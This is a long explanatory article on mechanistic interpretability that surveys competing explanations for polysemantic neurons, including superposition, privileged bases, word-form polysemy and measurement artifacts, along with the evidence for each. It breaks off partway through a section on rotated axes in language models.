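# Why Neurons Are Polysemantic: The Competing Explanations and the Evidence

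## Polysemantic neurons and the explanations on offer

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers have found such neurons in image models, language models and models that handle both, but they disagree about what causes them. The question comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a trained network's internals to work out how it does its task. If each neuron represented one thing, a list of the neurons would also be a list of everything the network represents. Polysemantic neurons prevent this, and how researchers can get a complete list despite them depends on why they form.

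### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network turns its input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, into a list of numbers, then passes that list through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer typically computes a new list by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applying an activation function to each sum separately. ReLU, one of the simplest activation functions, leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry in the resulting list is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the neurons sit in blocks called MLPs. The residual stream, a running list of numbers with no activation function of its own, connects the blocks.

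Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network does its task. Nobody assigns meanings to the neurons. Researchers find out afterwards what a neuron responds to, most often by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Sometimes they find nothing. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers long used as a test case, that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe boats. It also shows a neuron in GPT2-Medium, an early language model from OpenAI, that reacts strongly to commas in lists, but also to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

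Dog noses, metal poles and list commas are features, meaning properties of the input that a network represents. "Feature" is hard to define more exactly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature could be any function of the input, but then a mixture of cat and car would count as much as "cat" does. It could be any property that humans understand, but that would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might pick up before any human has described it. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they concede is slightly circular.

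The choice of definition matters more here than in most of interpretability. Under the broadest definition, no neuron is polysemantic, because whatever mixture a neuron responds to is itself a function of the input. Under the definition that Elhage and colleagues prefer, a polysemantic neuron responds to several things that would each have their own neuron in a large enough network, which already favours one explanation of the cause.

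The other idea needed is that of a feature direction. A layer with *m* neurons produces *m* numbers at a time, so its state is a point in an *m*-dimensional space, and each neuron is one of the coordinate axes. Many features seem to correspond to directions in such a space. In the classic case, from word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". If feature *i* has direction *w*ᵢ and is present with strength *f*ᵢ, the layer's state is

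*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃ + …

A feature whose direction lies along a neuron's axis affects only that neuron. If no other feature has a component along that axis, the neuron is monosemantic.

In general, nothing forces feature directions to lie along the axes. Rotating a word embedding and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow changes the coordinates but not the model's behavior. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with such a function has a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for the axes of such layers. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

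### How the observation came about

The idea that one unit might help represent several things is older than deep learning. Black and colleagues trace it in the connectionist literature to a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. The earliest report they could find for modern networks is *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016). Neuroscientists study a similar phenomenon in the brain called "mixed selectivity".

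Nguyen and colleagues wanted to visualise every kind of image that activates a given neuron. Earlier methods started from random pixels and adjusted them to maximise the neuron's activation, which tended to blend everything the neuron responded to into one muddled picture. They instead sorted images that activated the neuron into clusters, averaged the fifteen images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started the adjustment from each average. For the "grocery store" output neuron, this gave pictures of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the shopfront seen from the car park. They called such neurons multifaceted, found them at all levels of the network, and reported that those in higher layers had more facets.

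Most of this is not polysemanticity. A grocery-store neuron should respond to shopfronts too, because the training labels group these images together. Black and colleagues therefore reserve "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to *unrelated* features, and they find only one example in the supplement to the 2016 paper.

A year later, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert popularised neurons that respond to unrelated things in *Feature Visualization*, with an example that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. They wrote that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that networks consist of meaningful, understandable features, and presented polysemantic neurons as the awkward exception. They also described a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature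 appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in a later layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later layers could retrieve it, and called this superposition.

One of them, Cammarata, has since changed his mind. In October 2026 he wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out, that the circuit shows ordinary generalization and composition, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure. This removes the example the idea started from, but it doesn't affect the separate case that Elhage and colleagues made in 2022, when they trained small networks on artificial data with known features and found that the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

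### What an explanation has to account for

Near the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues list what researchers had seen in real networks, to check their theory against it. The list is equally useful for checking other theories.

Clean and mixed neurons often occur in the same layer, so any explanation of polysemanticity has to account for both. If a layer's features lay along random directions, unrelated to the neuron axes, practically every neuron would respond a little to many features, and clean neurons would be very rare. Yet the early layers of InceptionV1 contain many neurons that detect curves and little else.

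The share of mixed neurons also changes with depth, but the direction varies between models. In InceptionV1 it rises towards the output. In transformer language models, the neurons of the *first* MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic, though Elhage and colleagues report this from experience and give no count. Depth itself therefore can't be the cause, and they suggest that the rarity of features is. A floppy ear appears in fewer images than an edge does, and the features a first layer needs to distinguish the English "die" from the German, Dutch and Afrikaans ones are very rare.

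Cammarata offers a rival explanation for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. He retrained the network with the same model size and training data, but with architectural changes like those later designs adopted to help deep layers learn. The last layer went from almost no interpretable neurons to 99–100 percent "easily interpretable" ones. The features in the images were as rare as before, so if his judgement of the neurons holds up, rarity alone does not explain why the original neurons were so hard to interpret. There is considerable doubt about that judgement, since he describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis.

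Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that clean neurons seemed rare in large language models, though some vision models had many. They also noted that many neurons in language models look interpretable at their strongest activations but have other meanings at weaker ones.

Researchers disagree about how much mixing there is to explain in modern language models. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in these models can be strongly negative as well as positive. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He calls the audit preliminary, and the figures depend on the threshold set for weak activations. His colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire are more cautious. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*,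 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a related Qwen model and found that most neurons have either a single function or one that far outweighs the rest in its effects, but that some are "genuinely polysemantic". *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure, but the post itself only measures how many neurons a model needs on each token, or piece of text.

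Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron only by the inputs that activate it or also by what it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, considered both. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for an unrelated question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. So a neuron that is polysemantic by its inputs can still have a consistent effect on the output. Descriptions based on inputs alone are also known to mislead in other ways.

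### Three ways for a neuron to be mixed

The smallest possible case is a layer with two neurons and two features, "dog nose" with strength *a* and "metal pole" with strength *b*. The table gives each feature's direction as coordinates on the two neurons, the inner product of the directions (zero when they are at right angles), and the resulting value of each neuron.

| Arrangement | Dog nose | Metal pole | Inner product | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
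|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the axes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | *a* | *b* |
| Rotated | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.71*a* − 0.71*b* | 0.71*a* + 0.71*b* |
| Overlapping | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | *a* + 0.6*b* | 0.8*b* |
| Same neuron | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | *a* + *b* | 0 |

Each neuron responds to a single feature only in the arrangement on the axes. In all the others, both dog noses and metal poles affect neuron 1, and someone who studied that neuron by itself could not tell which arrangement was responsible. These arrangements differ in how much of the information survives.

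The rotated arrangement loses no information. The directions are still at right angles, so measuring the layer's state along the dog-nose direction returns exactly *a*, however strong the metal-pole feature is. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would make each neuron respond to only one feature again.

In the overlapping arrangement, the same measurement along the dog-nose direction gives *a* + 0.6*b*, where the extra 0.6*b* is interference. With two features and two neurons, a later layer can still remove it by subtracting 0.75 times neuron 2 from neuron 1. With a third independent feature, this kind of correction no longer works in general, because two neuron values are not enough to determine three unknown feature values.

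When both features are on neuron 1 with the same sign, the neuron holds only their sum, *a* + *b*, and no later layer can recover from these two neurons which feature was present. Neuron 2 is unused. A less severe version gives the features opposite signs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Neuron 1 then holds *a* − *b*, and its sign identifies the feature as long as the two are not present together.

The rotated arrangement needs at least one negative coordinate. Two directions are at right angles when their inner product, a sum of one product per neuron, is zero. If no coordinate is negative, the sum can be zero only when every product is zero, which means that no neuron carries both features. So features at right angles can't share a neuron in a layer where ReLU cuts off everything below zero and absent features leave the neurons at zero. Rotation needs activations that can go negative, as they do in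 the residual stream, or a bias that holds the neurons at a positive resting level from which they can move both up and down. Elhage and colleagues report that one of their toy models learned the second solution. Whenever the model had biases, training made them all positive, and the ReLU neurons then behaved as if they had no activation function.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis that may explain it, though the two terms are often wrongly treated as synonyms. The hypothesis is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them must overlap. This overlap causes little interference when the features are rare.

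A layer in superposition must have at least one polysemantic neuron, provided its features are unrelated. Every feature direction has a nonzero coordinate on at least one neuron, so when there are more features than neurons, at least two features must share a neuron. The argument guarantees only one such neuron. A layer of 100 neurons could hold 101 features by giving 99 of them a neuron each and putting the remaining two on the last neuron with opposite signs. A layer in superposition can therefore look almost entirely monosemantic. The link is weaker still if we count each neuron's two poles separately, as Cammarata does. A hundred neurons have 200 poles, so two features have to share a pole only when there are more than 200 features.

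The reverse inference fails because neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own. In the rotated arrangement, two features share two neurons without overlapping, yet both neurons are mixed. In the same-neuron arrangement, one neuron is mixed while another is unused. Researchers have also trained small networks that end up with polysemantic neurons despite having more than enough neurons for their features.

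Computation can also produce the appearance. Suppose that a layer has to work out the product of two quantities *x* and *y*. Since

*xy* = ¼(*x* + *y*)² − ¼(*x* − *y*)²,

a natural solution is to build some neurons that respond to the sum and others that respond to the difference. An observer who varied *x* and *y* one at a time would conclude that these neurons respond to two unrelated things. One could reply that the sum and the difference are the real features and that the observer was looking for the wrong ones. With no agreed definition of a feature, it is hard to say who is right.

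Superposition also assumes that features are directions, and Black and colleagues give some reason for caution about this. When they scaled up the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 without changing their direction, the meaning changed later in the network. For one picture, it changed from a cougar to a cheetah. Both are big cats, and Black and colleagues take the result as a sign that the view of features as directions needs amending more than discarding.

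The definition of superposition is not quite settled either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one with two conditions: each feature's direction must overlap with that of some other feature in the set, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The overlapping arrangement in the table meets both conditions, but it doesn't qualify under the definition that Elhage and colleagues use, which requires more features than neurons. Both definitions exclude the rotated arrangement.

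If a network's features are merely rotated, they can all be made readable by switching to a different set of axes, equal in number to the original. If they are in superposition, there are more features than axes, so no choice of axes can give each feature its own, and interpreting the layer requires more directions than it has dimensions. A method that works on rotated features may therefore fail on features in superposition.

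### The families of explanation

Explanations for polysemantic neurons fall into three families. According to architectural explanations, polysemanticity depends on which layers have a privileged basis, which activation function they use, and how much room the later layers have for what they must represent. According to explanations based on data statistics, the world contains far more features than any layer has neurons, and most features are absent from most inputs, so they can share neurons with little interference. According to explanations based on training, the mixing is partly an accident, because two features may happen to start out on the same neuron, or several solutions may reach the same loss and nothing in training favours the one in which each neuron represents a single feature.

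These explanations can all be true of one network, even of one layer. Rare features might account for most of the mixing in a first MLP layer, while an awkward architecture accounts for most of it in the last layers of InceptionV1. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. They consider three from an earlier review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves: rotation of the basis, redundancy caused by noise in training, and superposition under limited capacity. Bereska and Gavves had adopted superposition as their working hypothesis. Shi and colleagues agree that toy models show the trade-off superposition requires, but these models do not show how much of the polysemanticity in a real network comes from superposition.

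The feature directions in a toy model are parameters, so researchers can read them directly and compute their inner products. Nobody knows the directions in a trained network, so researchers have to estimate them, and the usual tools for doing so assume that features are sparse and lie along straight lines.

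## Polysemanticity that comes from the way neurons are measured

Researchers have to establish that a neuron is polysemantic before they can explain why. The usual methods may create some of the polysemanticity they report, and may also miss it in some neurons that seem to respond to only one feature.

### How researchers decide that a neuron is polysemantic

The simplest method, looking for what the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron have in common, covers a tiny part of the neuron's behavior. A neuron that responds strongly to dog noses and weakly to metal poles will look monosemantic if only dog noses appear among the top examples. The same will happen if a neuron's second feature is missing from the dataset. An observer can also mistake a monosemantic neuron for a polysemantic one by failing to notice what the examples share.

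Language models have too many neurons for people to inspect one by one, so researchers use other language models to describe them. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and gave GPT-4 the five that activated a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 then wrote one simple description per neuron, which leaves little room for a second, unrelated feature.

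Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the top-scoring neuron descriptions. They tested each description using words and phrases that fitted it and text from a large corpus that activated the neuron. On average, 64 percent of the strings that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50 percent of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the description. One neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week was inactive on "Thursday" but active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

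These descriptions had scored well because the score used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001" when it responds only to 2000. Five random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so the score will rarely catch the mistake. It can miss a rare second feature for the same reason. The audit also has a weakness: Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak. With a stricter threshold, some of these neurons might look less polysemantic.

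Newer methods can give a neuron several descriptions. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 text excerpts from the top one percent of a neuron's activations, sorted them into five clusters of similar texts, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. They rated a neuron as more polysemantic when its five descriptions were less alike. One GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic" responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

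This method can also make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. It always makes five clusters, and it groups whole excerpts by topic. A neuron that responds to a single common word will be active in texts on many topics, and Gemini, which gets one cluster at a time, may describe the topics instead of the word. Highlighting the active tokens, as Kopf and colleagues did, reduces this risk. They also found that their scores agreed well with human judgement, but the only rater was a co-author, who rated just six cases.

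For image models, researchers often use an overlap score. In a typical version, which *DUNE* (2026) adapts, they take the 30 examples that activate a unit most and convert each to a vector with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They then split the vectors into two clusters and subtract the similarity of the cluster centres from one. The score therefore depends on which images CLIP places far apart.

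*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) builds the observer's list of concepts into the score more explicitly. It clusters the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most, then multiplies three numbers: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the dataset's class labels, and how clearly each matches one of 1,602 text prompts. A neuron that mixes two textures will therefore score low if neither texture has a label or prompt, while a neuron that detects wheels could score high if its patches fall into one cluster of buses and another of tricycles.

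Gupta and Kumar found higher scores in the last stage of ResNet-50, an image classifier, than in the stage before it. But the last stage of a classifier is closest to the class labels, so a score that rewards matching those labels might rise even if the mixing did not. Their correction for chance is also flawed. They rotate the vectors at random to see how separated the clusters would be by accident, but a rotation preserves every distance and therefore every cluster. Kopf and colleagues, whose score doesn't use class labels, found no consistent trend with depth in language models.

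### Coherent patterns along random directions

Counts of monosemantic neurons usually depend on a person or a model finding a pattern in the examples that activate each neuron most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable such patterns are. They computed final-layer embeddings for sentences from four corpora using BERT, an early language model from Google. Annotators looked at sets of sentences with the highest values along 25 of the embedding's coordinates and found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets.

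Annotators found patterns for 82 percent of 33 random directions but for only 14 percent of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they were not simply finding patterns everywhere. The patterns were real similarities between sentences, but they were not specific to the coordinates. Sentences far out along any given direction tend to be close to one another in the embedding space, and neighbouring sentences tend to be alike.

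The patterns also depended on the corpus, because each corpus occupies only part of the space. One coordinate had confident but incompatible descriptions on three corpora, and annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across all four corpora. Someone who had used a single corpus would have concluded that many of these coordinates each represented a single pattern.

An estimate such as Cammarata's, that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in one model have one main job, is therefore informative only to the extent that random directions in the same layer would score lower, and it is unclear how much lower they would score. The BERT coordinates have no activation function of their own, so there was little reason to expect them to be cleaner than other directions, and MLP neurons may well be different. The samples were also small, and Shi and colleagues point out that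 the paper gives no confidence intervals. But Szegedy and colleagues had already reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models, too, seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

### One word with several meanings

Suppose a neuron in a language model is active for "bank" both in a sentence about loans and in one about a river. The neuron may respond to the word "bank", which is one feature, and a later layer may work out which kind of bank it is. Someone who compares the meanings will still call the neuron polysemantic.

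Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to separate the effect of the word from that of the meaning. They paired sentences in a two-by-two design, illustrated here with "bank":

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) in two sentences | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (lender) and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

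They tested nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, on 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which people have marked the sense of each word. For each sentence, they recorded the MLP activations at the target word and measured how similar the activations were within each pair.

Pairs that shared both word and meaning overlapped most, and pairs that shared neither overlapped least. In between, the same word with different meanings consistently produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To compare layers and models, Ait Hou and Hwa define a ratio

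*R* = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both same − both different),

in which each term is the average overlap of that kind of pair. *R* is positive when a shared word contributes more than a shared meaning, and 1 when the word accounts for all of the overlap. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, and in every model it stayed above zero at all layers.

The design somewhat favours word form over meaning. Two occurrences of "bank" have exactly the same form, but synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning, and the activations are taken at the position of the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa also argue that the models do more than carry over the similarity of their input, because *R* is higher in the first layer than in the raw word embeddings. This is true of the models that predict the next token, though in GPT-2 the difference is small (0.735 against 0.713).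 In BERT and ELECTRA, which read text in both directions, *R* is already lower in the first layer than in the embeddings. It looks as though word form enters with the input and gradually gives way to meaning.

Individual neurons in GPT-2 fit this account. Ait Hou and Hwa looked for each word's "form detectors", neurons that respond to the word consistently and more than to other words. They selected these neurons without using any information about the word's senses. Of the neurons selected, 67 percent responded about equally to both senses, and only 0.1 percent distinguished them sharply. Ait Hou and Hwa also found sparse autoencoder features that blend senses, which adds to other doubts about how to score sparse autoencoders.

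It is harder to say how much of the reported polysemanticity this explains, because the two main figures differ widely. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard scores to their own data, about 57 percent of the input pairs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic shared a word form. But when they corrected the scores for word form, only 6.5 percent of the flagged GPT-2 neurons in layer 6 lost that label, and the average across layers was 10.4 percent.

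The larger figure counts pairs of inputs and the smaller one counts neurons. If 100 pairs of inputs activate a neuron and 57 of them share a word, the other 43 may still be enough to keep it flagged. The correction also lowers the scores of only the top 50 form detectors per word, about 1.6 percent of a layer's neurons, so it ignores neurons less closely tied to a word. Ait Hou and Hwa call the result a conservative lower bound.

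The 57 percent applies only to words with several meanings. These words make up over 80 percent of frequent English vocabulary, but a neuron also responds to inputs outside a dataset built around them. Neither figure is the share of all polysemanticity that comes from word forms. Together, the figures suggest that the effect is large in tests that use ambiguous words, and that the correction used leaves about nine in ten flagged neurons still flagged.

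### Different concepts at different activation levels

Most counts of polysemantic neurons record only whether a neuron responds to a concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can miss differences in how strongly a neuron responds to different concepts. In the paper, "neurons" are coordinates of a model's hidden state, and concepts are the class labels of standard datasets, such as Sports and Business for news articles. A neuron counts as polysemantic if its activations rank in the top 30 percent for more than one class. In GPT-2, positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60 percent of their top neurons.

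If the two sets of top neurons were unrelated, they would overlap by about 30 percent. But ranking neurons by activation size inflates the overlap, because a neuron with large activations on every input ranks highly for every class even though it doesn't distinguish between them.

Haider and colleagues found that a neuron's activation values for each class formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In the top-ranked neurons, the distributions for different classes often had different centres and limited overlap. One neuron in a Llama model had middling activations on articles about computer chips, higher ones on technology articles with a business angle, and lower ones on articles that touched on sport or world news.

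They then tested whether these ranges matter to the model's output. To remove one class, they set its top neurons to zero either on every input or only when a neuron's value lay within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that class. In GPT-2, on encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, both methods cut accuracy on the target class by about 80 percentage points. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 15 points with the first method and by 1.5 with the second. Much of what the neurons contributed to different classes therefore lay in different ranges.

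However, they had fine-tuned GPT-2 on the classification task, which trains the model to separate the classes. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they had not fine-tuned, the range method still lowered scores on the other classes by 66 points, compared with 91 for the cruder method, so the ranges in that model evidently overlap a good deal.

A neuron's activation level can distinguish Sports from Business even though a count of responses would list the neuron under both. The neuron may even represent a single graded quantity. But each article in these datasets has only one label, so they don't test the hardest case, where two concepts are present at once. If a neuron adds the contributions of both concepts, its activation may fall in the range of a third, and the level alone would no longer identify which concepts were present.

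### Properties that nobody has named

All these problems arise because whether two inputs count as "unrelated" depends on the observer's list of concepts, and a neuron may track one property that isn't on the list. The "bank" neuron has two features if the list contains word senses, but one if it contains words. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that is active for both a password cracker and a Gospel, which looks polysemantic unless the list includes "the next word is John".

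The number of things a neuron responds to also depends on how finely an observer divides them. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the inputs of one language-model neuron into three clusters: familiar words with altered spelling, irregular strings of letters, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants. One could as easily call all three "odd spelling". According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron in a small language model. Merging related patterns could lower such an average. Language may also limit what an observer finds. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss properties that are hard to put into words.

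*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, considers whether this could explain all polysemanticity, meaning that every neuron would reveal one understandable concept if studied hard enough. It reports that many puzzling neurons do have a simple explanation, but others do not. Its best-known example is a neuron that responds to both cats and car fronts, which share no underlying feature as far as anyone can tell, according to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*.

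Failing to find a shared property doesn't prove that there isn't one. But the claim that a neuron responds to some unnamed property can't be refuted, just as no neuron is polysemantic if any function of the input counts as a feature. The claim becomes testable once someone names the property. If the cat-and-car neuron detected sleekness, other sleek objects should activate it, and cats and cars that are not sleek should activate it less. If a property passes such tests, there is good reason to call the neuron monosemantic. A property that only restates the known examples will fail on new inputs, as many of GPT-4's descriptions did.

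Better measurement can make neurons look either more or less polysemantic. Correcting for word forms removes some apparent polysemanticity, but using several corpora and including weaker activations often reveals more.

The strongest evidence that measurement doesn't explain all polysemanticity comes from toy models. Their features are known, so researchers can compute what share of a neuron's response belongs to its main feature without relying on anyone's list of concepts. Some neurons still respond to more than one feature.

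## Layers in which no direction is special

The simplest explanation for a mixed neuron is that nothing in the network counteracted the mixing. In some layers the coordinate axes are arbitrary, and the network does its task equally well whichever way they point, so a feature lies along an axis only by chance.

### Rotating a layer without changing the network

Suppose a network writes to a layer and reads from it only by multiplying with matrices. An input *x* puts the layer in the state *h* = *W*₁*x*, and the next layer receives *W*₂*h*. Now pick any rotation *R*, and replace *W*₁ with *RW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*R*⁻¹. The layer's state becomes *Rh*, with different numbers in its coordinates, but the next layer receives

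*W*₂*R*⁻¹ · *RW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*,

exactly what it received before. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use this example to show that a single neuron in such a network could represent any feature at all without affecting the output. The loss depends only on the output, so it stays the same. The usual penalty on large weights, the sum of their squares, stays the same too, because rotations preserve lengths. Nothing that training minimises favours one orientation over another.

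Suppose a layer's two coordinates hold the strengths *a* of "dog nose" and *b* of "metal pole", and the next layer computes 2*a* − *b*. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the state is (3, 1), the next layer's weights are (2, −1), and the output is 6 − 1 = 5. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns the state into (1.41, 2.83) and the weights into (2.12, 0.71). The output is now 2.12 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83, which is again 5, so the network behaves as it did before, even though each coordinate now depends on both features.

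### What an activation function changes

If the layer applies ReLU to each coordinate, the rotation no longer cancels. The table shows three inputs to the same small network and the layer's state after ReLU for each.

| (*a*, *b*) | State, on the axes | Output | State, rotated | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 5 | (1.41, 2.83) | 5 |
| (1, 3) | (1, 3) | −1 | (0, 2.83) | 2 |
| (0, 4) | (0, 4) | −4 | (0, 2.83) | 2 |

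For the last two inputs, the first rotated coordinate is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. The layer then produces the same output for both, so no choice of later weights can make the network's outputs differ. Some changes to the layer still leave the network's output unchanged, such as renumbering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. But these changes only reorder or rescale the axes, which is why such a layer has a privileged basis.

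Brown and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy. They applied a random rotation to a layer just before its activation function, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it. The later layers could not undo the rotation. When they did this to one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if those layers had never been trained.

Features can share neurons even in a layer with a privileged basis. The rotated network in the table fails because its next layer has to distinguish dog noses from metal poles. If the next layer needed only *a* + *b*, one neuron could represent the sum without losing any information that layer uses. And if a layer has to represent more features than it has neurons, some features must share neurons, regardless of the activation function. The activation function makes the axes different from other directions, but whether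 each feature gets its own axis depends on what the network has to compute and whether the layer has enough neurons.

A network's axes also vary from one training run to the next. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and looked for the best one-to-one matching between their neurons. The match was far from perfect and hardly changed as they widened the networks. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched *less* well than two untrained ones. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that hard tasks force networks to converge on the same axes, but its result is about minimal networks, and a wide network may have enough spare neurons that the result doesn't apply.

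There is some evidence that good axes help performance. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers while pushing one layer's axes either towards or away from those of a reference network. Whichever layer they chose, the classifiers pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. The researchers interpret this as evidence that activation functions make some axes better than others. But their alignment score also depends on the layer's overall geometry, so lowering the score may have damaged more than the choice of axes.

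### The residual stream and the MLP

A transformer contains both kinds of layer. Its attention and MLP blocks read the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and write to it by adding the output of another matrix. The rotation argument therefore applies to the stream, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). If features point in random directions, each of the stream's *d* coordinates should respond a little to every feature. A feature of strength 1 would contribute about 1/√*d* to each coordinate, or about 0.03 in the model they studied, where *d* was 1,280.

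This would explain why annotators of BERT's final embeddings found patterns about as often along random directions as along the coordinates. The amount of mixing Haider and colleagues found is also unsurprising, since their "neurons" were coordinates of a model's hidden state.

An MLP block, by contrast, applies its activation function between two matrices, so a rotation of its hidden layer doesn't cancel. The neurons of convolutional image models such as InceptionV1 also have activation functions, so the cat-and-car neuron is in a layer with special axes. So are the heavily mixed neurons that researchers report in the first MLP layer of language models. The rotation argument explains why a residual-stream coordinate should have no single meaning, but not why these neurons are mixed.

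### Comparing neurons with rotated axes

Researchers can also test the argument on trained networks. If a layer's axes are arbitrary, its neurons should be no easier to interpret than the coordinates produced by a random rotation. Szegedy and colleagues had compared the images that scored highest for individual units with those that scored highest along random directions in 2013. They found recognisable themes in both sets and concluded that the units were no easier to interpret than the random directions.

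In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. They studied the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise scenes. For each of the layer's 256 units, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent, and compared them with hand-labelled regions for 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole objects. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the area shared by the two sets of regions was more than 4 percent of their combined area. After a random rotation of the layer, 80 percent fewer concepts had a detector, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation lost no information, since a later layer could have reversed it.

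An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested. The disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues probably comes from the use of different measures. The top examples along almost any direction tend to resemble one another, but few directions pick out the regions of one labelled concept across a whole dataset.

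So the axes of these vision layers are special. But the results don't show how many of the units are mixed, because Bau and colleagues counted each unit only for its best-matching concept. A unit that responded to both cats and cars could have counted as a cat detector.

Rotation makes much less difference to the residual streams of language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models from six families. They compared each model with three kinds of target: the coordinates of another model, small regions (voxels) in brain scans of people reading sentences, and linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They matched each target with the model coordinate that correlated with it best on one set of inputs, then measured the correlation on other inputs. They repeated the procedure after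 randomly rotating the model's coordinates.

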